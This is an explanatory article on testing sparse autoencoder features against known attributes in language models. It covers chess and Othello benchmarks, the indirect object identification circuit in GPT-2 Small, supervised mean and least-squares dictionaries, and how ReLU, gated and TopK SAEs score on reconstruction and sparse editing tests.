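# Testing dictionary features against known attributes inside real language models

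## What dictionary features are and why known attributes are used to test them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. To make each prediction, it computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, which have no labels. Dictionary learning is a family of methods for making activations readable. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set, the dictionary, in the hope that each vector stands for one recognisable property of the text. A popular method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns its dictionary from activations alone, without being told which properties to look for. There is no list of correct properties to check the result against. Researchers partly address this by using attributes, which are properties of a prompt whose value the experimenter already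 knows, such as the country of a named city. They test whether the dictionary picks out the attribute, and whether changing the relevant entries changes the model's answer about that attribute without changing its answers about other attributes.

### Activations, directions and superposition

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back in. Information that early layers compute about a token reaches later layers through the residual stream, which makes it a natural place to train an SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many SAE tests, the vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers.

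The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in this space. An activation is then a weighted sum, $x \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is the direction for property $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the property is present. A feature is such a direction, or a small subspace that plays the same role. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak form, in which some are. Experimenters have found directions for sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places and for the relation between a country and its capital. They have also found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a spiral, so the strong form looks false. The weak form is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that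 a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies a model, a place in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset, all of which a test on a known attribute has to fix.

Superposition is the further idea that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these for features, with some interference between them, as long as few features are active at once. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It also suggests that researchers could separate the mixed features by finding a large dictionary in which each activation needs only a few entries.

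### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE evaluations, write the standard version as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The encoder maps the activation $x$ to a much longer vector $h$, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent. Its row of $W_E$ and its bias determine when it becomes active, and its column of $W_D$ is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The left-hand term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.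 The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token.

Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity:

- The ReLU SAE is the version above; its penalty has the side effect of shrinking the activations it keeps.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 directly and makes the penalty unnecessary.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same cut across a whole batch, so that one token can use more latents than another.
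- A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of nested subsets of its latents, each of which must rebuild the activation by itself, and this pushes common, general concepts into the earliest latents.

Another frequent entrant in the comparisons, the JumpReLU SAE, learns the threshold above which a latent counts as active.

All of these assume the additive picture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a description of how activations are generated, and the SAE as an attempt to reverse that process. A concept that lies on a circle doesn't fit this description, so there is no guarantee about how an SAE will represent it.

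### Why a low loss does not settle the matter

Both terms of the loss can be computed without knowing any true features. This makes training possible, but it also means the loss doesn't directly measure whether the SAE has found them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes the loss as a substitute for the real aim of finding meaningful features, and notes that the usual metrics are also indirect because the true features are what the SAE was supposed to find.

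A dictionary can do well on its training loss without finding the features it is meant to find. As an extreme case, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, imagine an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per token. Its latents could cover the space so densely that it reconstructs every activation perfectly at the lowest possible L0, yet they would have no structure. A milder version, called feature absorption, happens in practice. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent should activate both on text about pigs. But if the "mammal" latent stays off for pigs and the "pig" latent adds both directions to the reconstruction, the reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, so the sparsity term favours absorption.

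Measuring the damage to the model's predictions is of limited help. A common score, loss recovered, measures how much of the model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation, where zero is the performance with the activation removed. Removing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 that scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

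There is some evidence that a correct dictionary exists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if activations are sparse sums of features that occur in rich enough combinations, no other dictionary describes them as economically. They also trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. So SAE features are more stable than their reputation suggests. But agreement between SAEs doesn't show that the model uses the features they share.

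### What can be asked about one attribute

Suppose an SAE encodes the residual stream at the token "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is in the country of". The experimenter doesn't know what most of the active latents should be, but does know that Paris is in France and that its people speak French. The experimenter can therefore test whether a few latents identify the country, whether changing them changes the country the model names, and whether the model still gives French as the language of Paris after the change.

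A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label, and it is used to detect whether an attribute is present. A probe for "is in France" trained on the full activations of many city names shows whether the activations encode this information linearly. A probe trained on only the one or five latents whose average activation differs most between French and other cities shows whether the SAE has concentrated the information in one or a few latents. If the full probe does well and the small one does badly, the dictionary is at fault, not the model. Neither probe can show whether later layers use the information, which has to be tested by intervening.

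In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt about Tokyo, records the latents, and copies the chosen ones into a run on a prompt about Paris. The result is then decoded and put back into the residual stream. If the model now completes the Paris prompt with "Japan", those latents carry information about the country. Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. Zero ablation sets the chosen latents to zero, and mean ablation sets an activation to its average over the dataset. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues regard zero ablation as the stricter test of whether a concept sits entirely in a few latents. They reason that changing a few latents can flip an answer even when the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing removes the concept's influence completely only if the experimenter has found all of them.

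It is easy to change a model's answer about one attribute if the edit can change other attributes too. For example, copying the entire Tokyo activation into the Paris run will produce "Japan" for a prompt about the country, but also "Japanese" for one about the language. Tests of control therefore limit the number of latents or the size of the edit, or check directly whether other attributes changed, as the RAVEL benchmark does with facts about cities and other entities.

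These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline and a skyline for comparison. A baseline is the score of a simple alternative that the SAE ought to beat, such as an SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions, or one trained on the activations of a model whose own weights are random. A skyline is the score of a method that uses the labels, taken as the practical ceiling. A linear probe on the full activation provides the skyline for detection. For control, Makelov and colleagues use a supervised dictionary, a set of feature vectors computed from the attribute labels.

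### Where the known truth comes from

Ground truth is most complete when researchers plant the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match, but still explained around 67% of the variance in the activations. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, the explained variance rose to 71%, and TopK recovered 43% of the features, compared with 7–9% for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. These results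 are direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations reasonably well with the wrong dictionary, and getting that evidence required planted features.

Synthetic data may not resemble real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) plant 16,384 features in *SynthSAEBench*, with correlations and hierarchies among them, but still warn of "unknown unknowns", things real networks do that nobody has thought to model. They treat the benchmark as a minimum hurdle. An SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on real networks, but passing is weaker evidence that it will.

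*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) took a middle way by using two small transformers, one trained on transcripts of chess games and one on Othello. The input was only a list of moves, but linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from the activations. The rules of the game determine the true board after every move, so an attribute such as "there is a knight on f3" has a known value.

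They trained over 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the average, across board properties, of the best F1 score that any single latent achieves in predicting each property. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, how often the latent is right when active, with recall, how many of the true cases it catches. For board reconstruction, they labeled each latent with the properties it predicts with at least 95% precision, then rebuilt unseen boards from the labels of the active latents.

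| | Best SAE, model with random weights | Best SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is higher than coverage because many latents respond to a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. Such a latent reliably indicates both pieces but misses most boards with only one of them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the test suite and noticed that it averages Othello coverage over 192 properties, although the 64 for empty squares never count, so no SAE can score above 0.667. They left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the 2024 scores. If the same limit applies to the 0.52 in the table, that score is about 78%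 of the maximum, and the gap between it and the probe's score is smaller than it looks.

Comparing a trained model with one that has random weights helps show which scores reflect something learned in training. For the chess property "the player to move still has a queen", the best latent scored 0.96 in the trained model and 0.93 in the random one, since queens tend to be captured as the move count rises and the move count is easy to read from the input. For forks, where one piece attacks two others, the scores were 0.38 and 0.07, so the fork latent is the better discovery despite its lower score.

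Work on Othello also showed that probes can miss information a model has if their labels don't match how the model encodes it. Linear probes for black and white discs do poorly, with an accuracy of 62–75% according to Lee and colleagues. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the model encodes each square relative to the player whose turn it is, as mine, yours or empty. With those labels, accuracy rises to 99%. A model also may not represent a given fact about a game at all. Even a linear probe reached only 0.68 on chess forks.

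The larger drawback of board games is that they are not language, so a ranking of SAEs on them may not hold for language models. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues ran the chess test in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Their Matryoshka SAEs did not stand out from older designs and did somewhat worse at high L0. They based their main analysis on Gemma-2-2B instead. On SAEBench, which uses ordinary language models, Matryoshka SAEs lead on several measures of concept detection and separation.

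People want to interpret ordinary language models, where the ground truth is only partly known. An experimenter can know the profession in a biography or the names in a sentence, but not the full set of features behind any activation. A latent that matches no chosen attribute may be noise or a real feature nobody thought to label, and the test doesn't show which. Gao and colleagues, who checked SAEs against 61 labelled classification tasks, acknowledge that the approach relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. One safeguard is to establish first that the chosen attributes capture what the model computes. Makelov and colleagues did this before scoring any SAE on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small must finish a sentence with the correct one of two names.

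## Building a supervised dictionary for indirect object identification

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The subject (S), John, appears twice and the indirect object (IO), Mary, appears once, so the rule is to output the name that doesn't repeat. A supervised dictionary needs attributes that the model uses, and earlier work had found some for IOI. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, a post about the dictionary described below, uses IOI because it is perhaps the best-studied narrow but non-trivial ability of a real language model.

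### How GPT-2 Small performs the task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured the model's performance mainly by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference compares the two names:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S}) = \log \frac{P(\text{IO})}{P(\text{S})}$$

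GPT-2 Small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which means the right name was about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave IO a higher logit than S in 99.3% of sentences. Accuracy is lower because another token can score higher than both names. Makelov and colleagues measured about 91% on their own sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The logit difference also captures changes too small to alter the answer, so it can reveal the effect of a single component.

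Most of the computation for indirect object identification happens in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. A head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at every token up to and including that one. The match between the query and each key determines how much attention each token receives, and the head's output is the sum of the values weighted by attention.

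Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. They replaced a head's contribution along one path with what it would be in a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. This led them to a circuit, a subset of components that performs the task, of 26 heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John", where previous-token heads have left a record of the name. Both kinds of head pass on where the first "John" stood.
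2. At the final word "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and write into the queries of the name movers, which lowers the name movers' attention to John.
3. The name movers, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for each step. The name movers put an average attention of 0.59 on IO. When the researchers fed a name through the part of a name mover that determines what it copies, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the subject: its identity (avoid "John") and its position (avoid the second name in the sentence). Both matter, but position has the larger effect.

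The circuit explains the task well but not completely. When Wang and colleagues kept its 26 heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, 87% of the logit difference remained. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They included eight of these backups in the circuit, but a greedy search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. A dictionary built on this circuit therefore starts with a fairly reliable but possibly incomplete list of the important variables.

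### Three attributes and a sum of vectors

Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes taken from this account: IO, the name that appears once; S, the repeated name; and Pos, the order of the names. Pos is ABB when the IO name comes first ("Mary and John ... John") and BAB when it comes second ("John and Mary ... John").

They then assumed that an activation $a(p)$ at a given place in the circuit is roughly the average activation $\bar a$ plus one vector for each attribute value:

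$$a(p) \approx \hat a(p) = \bar a + u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}=\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}=\text{Pos}(p)}$$

For the sentence about the store, the three vectors are those for IO = Mary, S = John and Pos = ABB. Adding them to $\bar a$ gives a reconstruction with the same form as an SAE's, with $\bar a$ as the decoder bias and exactly three active features. It is less flexible in that each vector is either present at full strength or absent, whereas an SAE latent can be weakly or strongly active. This suits IOI because a name can't be partly repeated.

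They built a separate dictionary for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads at the relevant tokens, using 20,000 prompts to compute the vectors and another 5,000 to check them. The prompts used 216 names, so each dictionary has 216 vectors for IO and 216 for S, plus two for Pos. These vectors share a space of only 64 dimensions, so if the dictionary works, it is also an example of superposition in a real model.

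The simplest way to get the vectors is to average. For the vector of IO = Mary, take the average activation over all prompts where IO is Mary and subtract the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)]$$

Makelov and colleagues call the result a mean feature dictionary. It needs no training, and the vectors for one attribute don't depend on which other attributes the experimenter has listed. If no linear classifier can detect an attribute at some location, the averages for all its values approach the overall average as data accumulates, so the attribute's vectors shrink to zero.

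### When averaging works and when it misleads

Averaging relies on the attributes being independent. To see why, take an invented activation with two numbers, where the first encodes the IO name (+2 for Mary, −2 for Anna) and the second encodes the order (+1 for ABB, −1 for BAB). Suppose there are 100 prompts, in one of two mixtures:

| Prompt | Activation | Independent mixture | Correlated mixture |
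|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, ABB | (2, 1) | 25 | 40 |
| Mary, BAB | (2, −1) | 25 | 10 |
| Anna, ABB | (−2, 1) | 25 | 10 |
| Anna, BAB | (−2, −1) | 25 | 40 |

The overall average is (0, 0) in both mixtures. In the independent mixture, half of Mary's prompts are ABB and half are BAB, so the effects of order cancel out and the average for Mary is (2, 0). The average for ABB is (0, 1). These are the right vectors, and they add to (2, 1), the true activation for Mary with ABB.

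In the correlated mixture, 40 of Mary's 50 prompts are ABB. Her average is now

$$\frac{40 \cdot (2, 1) + 10 \cdot (2, -1)}{50} = (2,\ 0.6)$$

and part of the order has leaked into her vector. In the same way the average for ABB becomes (1.2, 1), with part of the name in it. Their sum is (3.2, 1.6) where the activation is (2, 1), because each vector counts some of the other's contribution a second time.

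The alternative is to fit all the vectors together by least squares, choosing those that make the total squared reconstruction error as small as possible:

$$\min_{u} \ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big\| a(p_k) - \bar a - \sum_{i} u_{i = a_i(p_k)} \Big\|_2^2$$

Here $i$ runs over the attributes and $a_i(p_k)$ is the value of attribute $i$ in prompt $k$. This is ordinary linear regression, which has a closed-form solution. Makelov and colleagues show that the best vector for a value is still an average over the prompts with that value, taken after subtracting the overall average and the vectors of the other attributes. In the correlated mixture, subtracting (0, 1) from Mary's ABB prompts and (0, −1) from her BAB prompts leaves (2, 0) every time. Least squares therefore recovers (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 1) for ABB from the skewed data too.

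Redundant attributes are the extreme case of correlation. If an experimenter lists the same attribute twice, averaging adds its vector twice, whereas least squares can split the contribution between the two copies.

The experimenters draw the names and their order in the IOI prompts at random, so the attributes are very nearly independent. The only constraint is that the two names must differ, which rules out one value in 216. Makelov and colleagues used mean dictionaries for their main results but recommend least squares in general. *SAGE* (2024), which applies supervised dictionaries to further tasks, follows that recommendation.

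### Editing one attribute

A dictionary of this kind comes with a simple rule for changing an attribute from $v$ to $v'$, which is to subtract the old value's vector and add the new one:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{i=v} + u_{i=v'}$$

Suppose the activation on one particular prompt with Mary and ABB is (2.1, 0.9). The reconstruction is (2, 1), so there is a remainder of (0.1, −0.1) that the attributes don't explain. Changing the IO name to Anna gives

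$$(2.1,\ 0.9) - (2,\ 0) + (-2,\ 0) = (-1.9,\ 0.9)$$

The first number now stands for Anna, and the second still stands for ABB. The rule edits the activation rather than its reconstruction, so the unexplained remainder doesn't change.

With the averages from the correlated mixture, the same edit subtracts (2, 0.6) and adds (−2, −0.6), which gives (−1.9, −0.3). The second number has changed sign, so an edit meant to change the name has also turned ABB into BAB. The quality of the vectors therefore matters for control as well as reconstruction.

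Makelov and colleagues edited whole groups of heads at once, such as the outputs of all name movers and their backups, because this has a larger effect than editing one head. They computed all the edited activations beforehand and inserted them together. Editing one layer after another caused problems in practice, because an edit to a name mover in layer 9 also changes the input to the name mover in layer 10, where a second edit may subtract a value that the first edit already removed.

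### Testing the dictionary

The vectors exist for any attributes the experimenter chooses, so Makelov and colleagues had to check whether the vectors describe what the model does. They first checked the reconstructions as a whole.

A reconstruction is sufficient if the model can still do the task with $\hat a$ in place of $a$. The sufficiency score is the logit difference after this replacement divided by the normal one, which averaged about 3.3 on their prompts. Necessity is about what the reconstruction leaves out. To measure it, they replaced the activation with $\bar a + (a - \hat a)$, which keeps the remainder and removes everything the three attributes explain. If the remainder contains nothing relevant, the model should do as badly as it does with the plain average $\bar a$. The score is

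$$1 - \frac{|\text{LD}_{\text{mean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{remainder}}|}{|\text{LD}_{\text{mean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{normal}}|}$$

where LD stands for the average logit difference. As an invented example, if the plain average lowered the logit difference from 3.3 to 1.0 and the remainder lowered it only to 1.2, the score would be 1 − 0.2/2.3, or about 0.91. The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests across the circuit, so three active features per activation capture most of what the task needs.

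Good reconstructions don't guarantee that each attribute has its own vector, so Makelov and colleagues next tested edits to the activations. IOI allows an unusually direct check because every prompt has a counterfactual that differs in only one attribute. An edit that changes IO from Mary to Anna, for example, can be compared with an interchange intervention, which inserts the real activation from the same sentence with Anna in Mary's place. They counted how often the arithmetic edit and the real activation led to the same next token. For IO and Pos, agreement was above 80% at every group of heads they tested. In the 2025 conference version, they also trained linear probes on the activations. After an edit, the probes mostly detected the new value of the edited attribute and the old values of the other two.

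The test is somewhat informative because the attributes share activations, so a dictionary has to separate them. Many locations in the circuit carry both S and Pos, and the queries of one name mover, head 10.0 (layer 10, head 0), carry all three attributes.

The editing test provides little evidence about S. At many locations, the model's unedited prediction already agreed with its prediction under the real counterfactual activation, so a perfect edit and a useless one would get similar scores. The two signals that Wang and colleagues found may explain this. Changing the subject from John to Tom in the S-inhibition heads alters the identity signal, but the stronger position signal still directs the name movers away from the same place in the sentence, and the model still answers "Mary". IO edits at the name movers' outputs avoid this problem because the counterfactual activation there contains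 a different answer. The claim that one vector swap controls an attribute is therefore well supported for IO and Pos but weakly supported for S.

Interpretability comes for free in a sense, because every vector represents its attribute value by definition. Makelov and colleagues set a harder test, which was whether the vectors also simplify the computation inside a head. Since a query and a key are each a sum of an average and three attribute vectors, the attention score between them splits into 16 dot products:

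$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} v_i \cdot u_j$$

Here $v_i$ are the parts of the query, $u_j$ the parts of the key, and $d = 64$. A poor dictionary would spread the score over many of these terms. For head 10.0, nearly all the terms apart from the averages were close to zero. The exceptions were S with S when the head attends to the subject, Pos with Pos at both names, and IO with IO at the indirect object. The circuit account predicts the S and Pos terms.

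The IO term was new and negative. Head 10.0 lowers its attention to the IO name as well as to the S name, so only Pos distinguishes the two. The other two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, show no such effect. Makelov and colleagues traced the IO information in the query of head 10.0 back to the outputs of those two heads, which identify the IO name one layer earlier. This is perhaps the best evidence for the dictionary, since nobody had built the pattern into it. Other ways of computing the vectors gave less sparse and less readable patterns.

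### Other dictionaries for the same task

These tests show that the IOI activations have a good sparse description, with three active features and attributes that people can understand. It may not be the only one, and Makelov and colleagues tried or considered several others.

Describing a prompt by its first, second and third names, a natural-looking choice that completely determines IO, S and Pos, produced reconstructions that preserved the model's performance poorly. This is partly because a sum of one vector per name cannot express Pos. After "Mary and John", a third name of John means ABB and Mary means BAB. After "John and Mary", these meanings are reversed, so a fixed vector for each third name cannot work in both cases. The attributes have to contain the right information in a form that can be represented by adding one vector per attribute.

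Another choice of attributes pairs each name with its position, so that "IO is Mary, in an ABB prompt" and "IO is Mary, in a BAB prompt" have separate vectors. This is more flexible than the original three attributes and can reproduce them exactly, by adding half of the Pos vector to the IO vector and the other half to the S vector. The fitted vectors roughly matched this construction. The original reconstructions explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in the paired ones, depending on the kind of head and activation, so the extra flexibility added very little. The two dictionaries still contain different vectors, and changing Pos takes two swaps in the paired one rather than one. Makelov and colleagues also tried a vector for the usual gender of each name plus a smaller correction for the individual name, and found no benefit for their tests.

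They described two further dictionaries as thought experiments. The first has one vector for every combination of IO, S and Pos, about 93,000 in total. Like the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues imagined, it would reconstruct perfectly with a single active feature. It would be useless for editing, because changing one attribute would mean replacing the vector that encodes all three.

In the second, each vector stands for a pair of names and each name belongs to two pairs, so the sum of two vectors picks out "Mary". An experimenter could still edit the name by changing a few vectors. But no single vector would point in the same direction as the supervised one for Mary, and each would also be active for another name. A test for one-to-one matches with the supervised dictionary would score this dictionary badly even though it is useful. Makelov and colleagues report that their SAEs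 resembled this arrangement more than any of the others. They therefore used the supervised dictionary as a standard of performance for SAEs, and let an SAE meet that standard with whatever latents it had.

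## Scoring sparse autoencoders against the supervised dictionary

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs at the same places in the IOI circuit where they had built supervised dictionaries, and ran the same tests on both. In their first results, from 2024, the SAEs captured much of the relevant information but gave poor control over it. With better training and newer designs, the best SAEs came close to the supervised dictionaries. Those SAEs were trained only on IOI prompts, though, and SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse.

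### The sparse autoencoders

Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs, the task SAEs, on activations from 20,000 IOI prompts. Each had 1,024 latents for a 64-dimensional activation, more than twice the 434 vectors in a supervised dictionary. They trained another group, the web-text SAEs, on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each of these had 8,192 latents, but the researchers discarded those that were active less than once in a million activations, which made up between 20% and 90% of the latents, depending on the location.

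Both groups used the standard ReLU design. Most task SAEs had an L0 below 25 and recovered over 80% of the logit difference that mean ablation removes. Most web-text SAEs had an L0 between 2 and 12 on web text and recovered between 40% and 90% of the model's performance there, so their quality varied a lot between heads.

Makelov and colleagues did not tune the SAEs exhaustively, because they mainly wanted to know whether their tests could distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They warned that more tuning might improve the scores significantly, and later tuning did.

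### Replacing and deleting reconstructions

The sufficiency and necessity test, which replaces an activation with its reconstruction or deletes the reconstruction, works for SAEs without any changes.

In the 2024 version, the task SAEs did significantly but not catastrophically worse than the supervised dictionaries, and the web-text SAEs did notably worse still. In the 2025 conference version, Makelov and colleagues describe the task SAEs as good on this test, but their assessment of the web-text SAEs is unchanged. They suspect that the training data is responsible. Sentences like the IOI prompts are a tiny part of web text, so an SAE trained on web text gains little from representing them precisely.

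This test doesn't depend on the three attributes or on any interpretation of the latents, so a bad score means the SAE has lost something the task needs. A good score is less informative, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without separating the attributes.

### Changing an attribute with a few latents

The sparse control test measures how well a dictionary separates attributes. A supervised edit swaps one known vector for another, but an SAE has no latent labelled "IO = Mary" and may represent Mary with several latents. Makelov and colleagues therefore searched for the latents to change in each edit.

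The search starts with a source prompt and a target prompt that differs from it only in the attribute to be changed. Let $a_s$ and $a_t$ be the real activations on the two prompts, and $L_s$ and $L_t$ the sets of latents active on them. Latent $i$ writes in direction $u_i$, with strength $\alpha_i$ on the source and $\beta_i$ on the target. The search looks for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add:

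$$\min_{R \subset L_s,\ A \subset L_t,\ |R \cup A| \le k} \Big\| a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_t \Big\|_2$$

The edit changes at most $k$ latents to get as close as possible to the real target activation. It starts from the real source activation because starting from the reconstruction gave worse results. Finding the best sets of latents exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on large cases, so Makelov and colleagues used a greedy algorithm that builds up the edit step by step.

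As an invented example, suppose the activation for Mary with ABB is (2.1, 0.9) and the activation for Anna with ABB is (−2, 1). An SAE has the following active latents, each named after the cases in which it is active:

| Prompt | Active latent | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, ABB | Mary or Jane | (1.1, 0.3) | 0.50 |
| Mary, ABB | Mary or Kate | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.30 |
| Mary, ABB | ABB | (0, 1) | 0.20 |
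| Anna, ABB | Anna or Ruth | (−1.2, 0.3) | 0.54 |
| Anna, ABB | Anna or Beth | (−0.8, −0.3) | 0.26 |
| Anna, ABB | ABB | (0, 1) | 0.20 |

With $k = 2$, the search removes "Mary or Jane" and adds "Anna or Ruth". The result is (−0.2, 0.9), a little over halfway to Anna. With $k = 4$, it swaps all the name latents and reaches (−1.9, 0.9), which is nearly right. So an SAE can do well on this test without a separate latent for each name, but it needs more changes than the supervised dictionary.

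The last column is for measuring the size of an edit. The weight of a latent is its share of the reconstruction $\hat a$, leaving out the decoder bias $b$:

$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(\alpha_i u_i) \cdot (\hat a - b)}{\|\hat a - b\|_2^2}$$

The weights of all the active latents add up to 1. The edit with $k = 4$ removes a weight of 0.8, the same as the weight of the supervised vector for Mary, (2, 0), in the supervised reconstruction, (2, 1). This measure is necessary because an edit that changes few latents can still be large. If an SAE had one latent for every combination of attributes, swapping a single latent would always produce the right activation, but it would remove a weight of 1, replacing the whole reconstruction.

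The search optimizes only for closeness to the target activation. Makelov and colleagues scored the resulting edits the same way as the supervised ones, by how often the model predicted the same next token as it did with the real target activation.

They tried edits of 2, 4 and 6 latents with the task SAEs. These edits could change Pos but could change IO only slightly, even with more latents than the two vectors in a supervised edit. The most successful edits also removed more weight than the supervised ones, although they didn't overwrite the activation completely. For S, the results were mostly uninformative, as with the supervised edits, except in the queries of the name movers, where the SAE edits seemed to fail.

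Edits with the web-text SAEs often had to change at least 32 latents to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes 32 were not enough. The weight removed often approached 1. Most of these SAEs have 2 to 12 active latents on ordinary text, so 32 changes may cover nearly all the latents active on both prompts. Even the successful edits are therefore weak evidence that these SAEs separate the attributes.

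### Better training and newer designs

The task SAEs had scored poorly on control partly because of how the researchers trained and chose them. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, published soon after the first version, describes the original choice as "unfair to SAEs". For the new experiments, Makelov adopted several training techniques from recent work, such as resetting inactive latents and lowering the learning rate towards the end. He also chose the sparsity penalty and the stage of training that brought edited activations closest to their targets. The scores improved, but he didn't test which of these changes was responsible.

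He also tried gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. When he exchanged only two latents, the same number as in a supervised edit, gated SAEs nearly matched the supervised dictionary. They removed more weight, but not drastically more. The ReLU SAEs were still much less accurate.

TopK SAEs did better still in most cases. Makelov (2024) fixed them at three active latents, to match the three attributes, and used only the final stage of training. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* reports that the quality of their edits can almost match that of the supervised features. The 2025 version of the main paper reports a similar result. ReLU SAEs are markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, while gated and especially TopK SAEs are competitive with it. Allowing changes to more than two latents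 helped the ReLU SAEs only marginally, so the strict limit doesn't fully explain their poor results.

The selection method makes the result for gated SAEs somewhat less impressive. Choosing an SAE by how well it edits requires pairs of prompts with known attributes, so the selection used labels even though the training didn't. The TopK result is less open to this objection, because Makelov didn't search over penalties or stages of training. But he knew that three was a sensible number of active latents only because earlier work had identified three attributes. Someone studying an unfamiliar task wouldn't have this information.

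The new experiments also showed which training metrics are useful for choosing an SAE. At each location, Makelov compared 56 SAEs, taken from 14 stages of training with each of four penalties. L0 predicted how close an edit would come to its target better than the recovered logit difference did. So an experimenter who wants to control the model may pick the wrong SAE by choosing the one with the best reconstructions.

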